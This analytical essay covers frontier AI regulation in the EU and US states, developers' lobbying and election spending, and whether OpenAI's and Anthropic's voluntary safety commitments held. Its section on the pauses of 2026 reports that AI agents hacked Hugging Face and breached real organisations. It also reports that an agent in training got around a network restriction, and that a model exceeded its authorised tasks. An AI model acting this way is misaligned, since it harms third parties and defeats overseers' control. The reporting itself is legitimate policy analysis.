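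Meta is still subject to the act without signing the code, and will have to show compliance in some other way. Signing the code is therefore weaker evidence of support than endorsing a bill, because refusing would not have exempted the signatories from the law. It does show that they thought they could accept the safety chapter, which lets officials see more of a developer's precautions than SB 53 does. The fines are also much larger than SB 53's, at up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

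The table brings the European and American rules together. Penalties for the code are those in the AI Act.

| Rule | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Main addition to existing frameworks | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, July 2025 | Write a safety framework and report risks to the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Regulators examine the developer's risk assessments | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025; xAI signed the safety chapter; Meta refused |
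| California SB 53, September 2025 | Publish and follow a framework; report most incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Penalties for breaking the framework | Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025; OpenAI supported it only after signature; associations of Google and Meta opposed it unless amended |
| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 | Similar, with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million | Faster reporting | OpenAI and Anthropic supported the amended law in December 2025 |
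| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Similar to New York, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Outside checks on compliance | OpenAI listed it in September 2026 among laws it had supported; Anthropic had backed a rival bill with audits that spring |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, September 2026 | Auditors must register; the state designates independent verifiers | Unregistered auditors may not conduct covered audits | No compulsory audit, but standards for auditors | OpenAI endorsed both on 9 September 2026, after they passed |

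OpenAI and Anthropic mostly supported rules that made existing practices compulsory. Among the American laws, the main exception was Illinois's audit requirement. None of the American laws in the table lets an official stop a release because the model is too dangerous.

### Whether the rules protect the largest developers

AFP reported that critics close to the White House accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying they are lobbying for rules that will protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a version of this argument from Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems. Kimura argued that the monitoring OpenAI wanted California to require would need staff, technology and review committees that a large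 company could afford but a newer one might not. He said this could create a regulatory "moat" around OpenAI, though he accepted that the protections might also be necessary.

OpenAI had used much the same reasoning against state rules a year earlier. In its 2025 letter to Newsom, it wrote of compliance costs, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

The enacted laws require little of most small firms. SB 53 and SB 315 require only developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework, and Illinois applies the same limit to its audits. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a short description of each new model and report serious incidents, but few start-ups can afford to train at that scale. Anthropic praised SB 53 for exempting start-ups, and Lehane wanted federal rules to cover only a handful of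 well-resourced laboratories.

Compliance would probably take a larger share of revenue from a medium-sized company that has just crossed the threshold than from a larger one, because much of the work would be similar for both. If audits and reporting cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, they would take 1 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but 0.025 per cent from one earning $20 billion. Fines that rise with revenue, which Anthropic proposed in June 2026, would correct part of this imbalance but would not make the audits cheaper.

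Advocates of open models have a more specific worry about the many small companies that build products by fine-tuning large models published by others. The Illinois text counts the computation used in the original training as well as any later fine-tuning, so an official could argue that a small company fine-tuning a very large open model is a frontier developer, even though it did little of the training. With revenue below $500 million, the company would be exempt from the audit and the duty to publish a framework, but it might still have to publish model information and report incidents. Legislators could remove the doubt by counting only the computation a company uses itself, but a company could then make a model much more dangerous through modest fine-tuning without being covered by the law.

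Large open-model developers have less reason to object to SB 53 than to SB 1047. SB 53 doesn't make them guarantee how others will use a downloaded model, and they can write a framework suited to open release. Lehane also wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that America needs both open and closed models. Yet in a Guardian interview quoted by The Next Web, he described open models, many of them Chinese, as a source of persistent attacks that superior models would have to repel. Open-model advocates can reasonably ask which of these views OpenAI's lobbyists would favour if Congress had to choose.

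The history of SB 53 suggests that large developers did not design it to burden rivals. Its sponsors were three advocacy groups, OpenAI withheld support, and industry pressure mostly made the bill less demanding. A developer seeking to exclude smaller competitors would have had little reason to want the revenue threshold raised from $100 million to $500 million. A subtler self-interest is still plausible, because Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety frameworks and staff, so compulsory frameworks could cost them less than they would cost other large developers that had invested less in safety.

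OpenAI's newer requests are harder to judge. The company said its strengthened safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", which supports Kimura's point that competitors would find them expensive. But a model that can break into other companies' computers is dangerous whether its developer earns $5 billion or $50 million. A rule based purely on capabilities would have to cover both developers, while Lehane also wants to spare start-ups and small developers. These two aims are compatible for now because few small companies train frontier models, but he expects models from outside the leading laboratories to catch up with today's frontier.

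## What developers and their executives spent on politics

By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for binding federal rules. Such a request costs a company very little, so its political spending is a useful check on what it wants. The public can see companies' quarterly lobbying reports and the donors that super PACs must report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

### Lobbying in Washington

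| Developer | 2023 to 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 in late 2023, $1.76 million in 2024, $2.99 million in 2025 | $3.75 million, January to September |
| Anthropic | $210,000 in 2023, about $4.9 million in 2024 and 2025 together | $5.64 million, January to September |
| Google | Usually more than $3 million a quarter | About $6.5 million, January to June |
| Meta | $6.5 million in the last quarter of 2025 | $7.08 million, January to March; $5.9 million, July to September |

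For the years up to 2025, OpenAI's figures come from Ithildin, an unsigned compilation of the company's filings, and Anthropic's come from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, gives the same three-year total for OpenAI, $5.01 million. For 2026, the table adds the half-year totals in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times, to the July–September figures in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta's figure for its latest quarter, from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Semafor, 2026), was the highest of any big technology company. Meta spent more in the two 2026 quarters shown than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in the first nine months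 of the year.

These totals are approximate. Companies round to the nearest $10,000, and some include state lobbying that does not belong in a federal report, as ProPublica points out. Payments to outside lobbying firms are a bigger problem. Ithildin adds $1.94 million of them to OpenAI's own figures, but a company with in-house lobbyists should already have included these payments in its total, so the sum probably counts some money twice. Anthropic's total for 2024 and 2025 may also include double counting. Legis1, which tracks filings, attributes only $3.92 million to Anthropic's in-house team.

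Companies differ in how specifically they report what they lobbied on. Anthropic (2026) named several bills in its report for January to March, including the KIDS Act on children's online safety, the AI OVERWATCH Act on chip exports, and the annual defence bill. From July to September it also lobbied on a bill about data centres' electricity costs. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 names no bills. OpenAI spent $890,000 that quarter and listed its subjects as artificial intelligence, cloud computing, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. The Trump administration was pressing Congress to override state AI laws at the time, but the report doesn't show how much of OpenAI's lobbying, if any, was about that.

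OpenAI's early filings were more specific. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four bills, including the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to computing power, and a bill to make federal agencies manage AI risks. The filing omits OpenAI's position on the bills, but OpenAI had endorsed the CREATE AI Act in its letter against SB 1047. Press reports sometimes provide a company's position too. Albergotti reported for Semafor, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic had lobbied Congress against a ban on state AI regulation.

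Google and Meta mostly report lobbying on subjects other than AI safety. According to Quiver Quantitative (2026), Meta's topics at the start of 2026 included election integrity, taxes on digital services and trade agreements. Google lobbied on online advertising, copyright and the NO FAKES Act, which concerns digital imitations of real people (Quiver Quantitative, 2026). State records also show a range of subjects. In Ohio in late 2025, Meta's *View Employer Legislative AER* (2026) listed bills on deepfakes, parental controls in app stores and prompt payment of building contractors, while Google's *View Employer Legislative AER* (2026) listed a law on retail electricity. A company reports one federal sum for all its subjects, so outsiders cannot work out how much of Meta's $7.08 million went on AI safety. The two companies have a far larger presence in Washington than the newer developers.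 Fortune (2026) counted 88 lobbyists for Google's parent company and 86 for Meta in the first quarter.

### Leading the Future and Public First

The election money was much larger. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 and copied the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake. Fairshake had built up a big fund, used it against candidates who favoured regulation, and rewarded friendly candidates in both parties. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) describes one affiliate for Democrats (Think Big), another for Republicans (American Mission), and a non-profit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its main committee reported $50.3 million to the FEC.

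Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million to the super PAC Leading the Future in 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. HR NEWS does not name OpenAI itself as a donor, but Perplexity, an AI search company, gave $100,000. Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. In practice, it has worked for a light federal framework that would override state laws.

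The Brockmans' gift was nearly three times what OpenAI reported for federal lobbying from late 2023 to September 2026. An executive's donation isn't company policy, so OpenAI's total shouldn't include it. But many OpenAI employees thought the gift reflected on the company. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report, they objected so widely that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Not all of Brockman's political donations concerned AI policy. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the couple's contributions at $50 million, mainly to Republicans, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that $25 million went to President Trump's political committee.

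In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million of company money to Public First, a group that backs candidates of both parties who favour AI safety rules. Its stated reason, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), was the need for "flexible regulation" that would still let people benefit from AI. The gift was about three and a half times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year, and about a third of the $63 million that Public First says it put into the elections. NDTV Profit also names Dario Amodei as a funder, but doesn't say how much he gave. Anthropic also set up a conventional political committee, AnthroPAC. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) explains that employees fund it and may each give up to $5,000 a year.

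Meta has run its own super PACs since 2025, mainly for state elections. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, was the largest donor connected with a frontier developer and put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections. He has many interests besides AI, including rockets and cars, so the sum is weak evidence of what xAI wants from AI law.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the state's RAISE Act, ran in 2026 for a safely Democratic congressional seat in Manhattan. He promised mandatory reporting and independent safety tests for frontier models. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat him in the June primary. He was the only candidate it had opposed, and it had spent more on his race than on any other.

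The advertisements Transformer describes attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies immigration authorities, for taking donations from its employees, and for accepting help from the rival super PACs. They did not criticize his law. Palantir was an odd subject for the group to choose. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, is one of the group's donors, and Bores says he quit the company over its immigration work, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*.

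Bores had more AI money behind him than against him. Public First spent $15 million to support him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged $3.5 million. Transformer put total spending by all the AI groups at over $27 million, of which about $19 million would have been on his side.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June, with 34 or 35 per cent of the vote to Lasher's 39. It is unclear how much the advertisements contributed. Lasher had worked for the retiring congressman and for Governor Hochul, both of whom endorsed him, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million on him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by making him famous. Leading the Future did not gain a dependable ally either, as Lasher told the two big AI companies in his victory speech, "I won't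 be taking my cues from either of you".

The spending may have been meant mainly to deter other legislators from regulating AI, an effect Bores warned about during the campaign. Fairshake had used the same method in 2024, when it spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Spending $8 million in a single primary could deter state legislators whether or not it changed the result. The advertisements were about Palantir, so the vote is poor evidence that New Yorkers disliked Bores's law.

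### The November elections

Both networks claimed success in November. NDTV Profit reported soon afterwards that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates had won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. The network had spent at least $54 million.

The first record looks much better than the second, but many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how safe races raised the success rate of Fairshake, a crypto group. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, then advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs, counted together, had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November. Much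 of the money spent on those losses was Fairshake's, so the AI groups' own record in close races is less certain.

The two AI networks put $50.7 million into the primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to an analysis of FEC records by The Intercept, summarised by HR NEWS. Late in the campaign, Leading the Future spent most heavily on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. It and a closely linked new committee spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on her, depending on the count, but she lost. Republicans in North Carolina and Montana also lost after American Mission had helped each of them with more than $500,000, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

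Several Republican candidates backed by Public First also lost. But two of the candidates it backed who won, Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Wiener in California, had written state AI laws. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, the group had given $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener.

The advertisements competed with a strong national swing to the Democrats and with voters' opinions about AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Winning candidates did not always adopt their backers' positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

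The network wants less regulation, and it can succeed even if only a minority of Congress supports it, because stopping a bill is easier than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have 56. A bill like Trahan's would therefore need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat supported it.

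### How the spending compares with the letters

Of the developers, Anthropic's spending most closely matches its letters. It told Congress that it opposed removing state laws with nothing to replace them, reportedly lobbied against the ban, and paid a group that helped elect the legislator who wrote the California bill it had endorsed. Its lobbying budget is weaker evidence than the $20 million gift, because the same filings also list defence procurement and the Pentagon's policy on acceptable uses of AI, in which the company had a commercial interest. Public First chooses its own candidates, so some of the money went to people who disagree with Anthropic on some bills.

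OpenAI is harder to assess. The company supported the amended RAISE Act in December 2025. Six months later, the Leading the Future network, which OpenAI's president had helped to fund, spent more than $8 million against the man who wrote the act. The network could answer that it opposes state laws in general and that OpenAI also prefers federal ones. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, suggests a less flattering way to reconcile the positions, which is that OpenAI cares about who writes the rules. Lehane, of OpenAI, has called the turn to state laws "reverse federalism". But he said in September that states should keep raising their standards until Congress acted, while the network wanted Congress to override them.

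Brockman canceled his second gift that same month, which brought his spending closer to the company's stated position but did not recover the first $25 million. A state legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill like Bores's could reasonably give the advertisements more weight than OpenAI's endorsement, since the endorsement would not help pay for a campaign.

The records don't show how much effort Google and Meta put into opposing state AI laws. Both asked the Trump administration for federal preemption in 2025, and Barchart lists AI oversight among the topics on which Meta lobbied at the end of that year. They may have campaigned hard against state laws, or held a few meetings about them while lobbying mostly on privacy and advertising.

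## Whether the commitments held without a law behind them

A voluntary commitment can replace a law only if the company keeps it when doing so becomes expensive. Outsiders can rarely see whether a company follows its own rules from day to day, but they can read what it publishes about its conduct and compare successive versions of its promises.

### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insiders who might steal model weights. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item described; leaks and press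 reports did not count.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. Apple scored lowest with 13. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, so the developers with most at stake in frontier safety laws also had the best public records. xAI never signed these commitments, so it has no score.

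Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none got full marks. Meta was among the eleven, but its zero matters less because it was publishing the weights of its main models anyway. Companies averaged 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is surprising because a reward works only if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. All sixteen had published descriptions of what their models could do, which also serve as advertising.

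A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its word, since it may do the work in private and has good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that undercut it, because the White House had never defined what would be enough to meet a commitment.

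That vagueness affected the grading. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of 480 answers, about three-quarters. The whole team then settled the rest. If trained readers with a rubric disagree that often about whether a company has kept a promise, the company can nearly always claim that it has.

The study also cannot show what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, but the researchers suspect that the early signers scored higher because their business practices fitted the commitments better. However, a legislator who hears that the commitments make a law unnecessary has the same public evidence as the researchers, and more than a year after most companies had signed, there was none for nearly half the items.

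### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Safety frameworks are harder to grade because companies keep revising them. OpenAI's April 2025 update to its framework included a clause that lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause.

Two of the conditions, staying more protective than the rival and not meaningfully raising the overall risk, get easier to meet as the rival behaves worse. If a competitor released a model with no filters that could coach a novice through making a biological weapon, OpenAI could remove most of its own filters and still be more protective. It could also argue that its model added little to the overall risk, because anyone who wanted such help could get it from the competitor. OpenAI would make these judgements itself, including whether the risks had really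 changed. The duty to announce any change is the most useful condition, since legislators would at least learn that the voluntary system had started to break down.

### What Anthropic promised about pausing

Anthropic made a larger change. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, opened by citing "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A model might turn out during training to need the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic's name for stronger protection against theft. If that protection was not in place, Anthropic promised that "we will pause training until we have implemented" it. Anthropic would also withdraw a model already in use if no stopgap could make it safe enough.

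Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, and maintaining a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments". Much of what used to be required for future models, such as security against theft by foreign governments, is now a recommendation for the industry.

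Anthropic still promises to delay models in two situations, and a hypothetical case shows how they work. Imagine that it has trained a model able to squeeze two years of AI progress into one, and cannot yet stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. Under version 2.2, it would have needed security against state-level thieves. Under version 3.0, the outcome depends on the competition:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
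- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until it matches their precautions.
- If even one of those competitors is careless, neither promise applies.

In the last case, Anthropic may go ahead, but it has to explain in a Risk Report why the benefits justify the risk. If the explanation relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

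The earlier policy also let Anthropic weaken its safeguards. The 2023 version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, but from October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis that Williams and Freund published with the research group GovAI, describes the new policy as a reversal of the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it might weaken if rivals were lax, but now begins with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals are careful or if it is well ahead. Williams and Freund had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

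Anthropic promised that if it used the old exception, it would invest "significantly in making a case to the U.S. government for taking regulatory action". The 2026 version has a weaker requirement that a Risk Report that justifies going ahead by pointing to competitors must also describe what Anthropic did to encourage appropriate regulation. Both clauses tie relaxing a voluntary commitment to support for regulation, which is the opposite of using the commitment to forestall a law. Neither clause would help much if legislators had already decided that the voluntary commitment was enough.

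### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued mainly that one developer cannot make the world safe by stopping alone. If the company paused and others did not, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened. According to Semafor, an executive made the same point to TIME, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

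Anthropic explicitly included the lack of regulation in its reasoning, blaming a combination of unclear danger thresholds, "an anti-regulatory political climate" and future safeguards that no company could easily achieve on its own. On the safeguards, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have nominally kept its promise by defining the safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

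Williams and Freund report another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced a very expensive response or a pause. Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, led the work on the new version and argued this at length.

Anthropic's argument counts against the view that voluntary commitments can do the job of a law. In 2023 the company presented its policy as a prototype for regulation. The regulation in place by early 2026 was mostly about disclosure, and Anthropic then concluded that it could not keep the strictest part of its policy in force alone. Its account may be self-serving, since the change also removed a commercial risk, but the reasons it gave would apply at least as strongly to a company that cared less about safety.

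### Whether this broke a promise

Anthropic was never required to pause, so it never refused to. It had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 of its policy lowered none of the protections already in place. The new version changed what would happen with more dangerous models later. On a literal reading, Anthropic broke no promise, because the policy had always allowed amendments.

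Critics answer that Anthropic had encouraged people to read the policy as binding. thezvi collected their evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had argued with Campos about scaling policies in 2023, once rebuked a sceptic by insisting that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". After Anthropic revised the policy, he said he had meant only that it stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

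Habryka thought Anthropic's old policy was unworkable and that the company was right to abandon it, but that a company should still face consequences for breaking its promises. He believed Anthropic had benefited from the promise while it lasted, because people who worried about AI were more willing to accept the company's work. His complaint stops short of a charge of bad faith over safety, but it is close to the accusation that developers profit from promises that later lose value.

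Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company was trying to find firm commitments that would have the most effect in a less promising political environment. "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point, which is sad," he wrote. He added that the new commitments still meant something, especially the greater transparency involving outside parties. Habryka responded that a commitment is not firm if the company is still experimenting with it.

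An earlier, smaller revision also supports the critics. On 14 May 2025, the same month ASL-3 came into operation, Anthropic decided that its security no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning people with access to the systems that process model weights. It explained that the main biological danger came from many users tricking a model into helping them, not from a few employees stealing it. That may well be right, but a company that can narrow a requirement in the month it starts to apply is under much less pressure than one that has to persuade a regulator.

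Williams and Freund initially reacted negatively to the new policy but came to view it more favorably. They preferred an honest statement of what Anthropic would do to a promise it would not keep, and they valued the Risk Reports because these also cover some models used only inside the company. They still worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the reports, and that Anthropic would largely be assessing itself. They also thought that if competition makes voluntary restraint impossible, as Anthropic argued, the company should press harder for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic partly addressed that criticism in June 2026, when it proposed giving government the power to block dangerous releases.

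Later versions moved slightly back towards the old promise. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in cases beyond those on its list, and by July it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. It also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to call for outside review of a Risk Report. At the same time, it narrowed the group of employees entitled to see an unredacted report from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people, citing secrecy and the company's growth.

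### Promises that the law does not reach

California can now fine a developer for breaking its published safety framework, but the developer can decide which document counts as that framework. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties in California and Europe. OpenAI identifies this document as its framework under the California statute and says it covers the "baseline legal requirements", while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

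If OpenAI promised a particular test only in the Preparedness Framework and then skipped it, California's Attorney General could not rely on the broken promise alone. The state would also have to show that the promise formed part of the legal document, or that OpenAI had misled people in some other way. Companies have a reasonable motive for keeping the two documents separate, because they might promise less if every ambition carried a possible fine. As a result, the most demanding promises can remain voluntary even in a state that enforces frameworks.

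### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has also shown restraint since the summer of 2026. It stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Axios reported the pause in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

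On 20 September, in another incident, an agent in training got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use of tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

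Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. The company disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The written frameworks only partly explain these decisions. OpenAI's framework requires a halt at the Critical level, but OpenAI announced its August pause two weeks before it gave GPT-6 Astra that rating for cybersecurity. It had already said that it could not rule the rating out, so the framework may have influenced the decision without requiring it. The framework explains the case of GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because it sets thresholds in only three fields, and a tendency to exceed instructions is not one of them. Outside the two situations it listed, Anthropic's July policy required the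 company only to consider a pause. At both companies, the incidents seem to have influenced the decisions more than the thresholds did.

The companies did more than they had promised and deserve credit for that. Their conduct also weakens the claim that a developer cannot stop unless its rivals do, since OpenAI held back a finished model during intense competition. However, the two cases are not fully comparable, because a pause of a few weeks sets a developer back much less than the years Anthropic feared it might need to secure a far more dangerous model.

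The pauses had weaknesses as a substitute for law. They came after models had attacked other people's computers, while a safety framework is meant to act before that happens. The companies also chose what to stop and when to restart. Some of their restraint may have come from existing law, since a company whose software breaks into someone else's systems may face lawsuits or investigations. Some may also have come from OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public.

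### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for the subject. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

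The accord's use of an outside auditor goes further than the 2023 White House commitments, which promised testing by outsiders but no regular check on the company itself. The accord also includes xAI and Meta, which had been slower than OpenAI or Anthropic to support binding rules. But a signatory that dismissed its auditor, or hired a lenient one, would face no penalty under the accord. The FRONTIER Act would make audits compulsory.

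The Biden administration had described its commitments as a first step towards binding obligations. Trump presented the accord as a way for companies to "self-police", in the words of the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), and vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. His administration was also trying to override state laws, so it is fair to read the accord as his preferred alternative to strict regulation, at least for now. But the White House had proposed a light national standard in March, so he had not ruled out a federal statute.

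The companies that signed the accord did not necessarily see it the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for binding federal rules earlier that year, and signing was consistent with that request as long as they kept making it. Google and Meta had made no comparable request, so they could more easily use the accord as a reason to wait. Trahan did not wait, and announced the stricter revision of her bill seven weeks after the signing.
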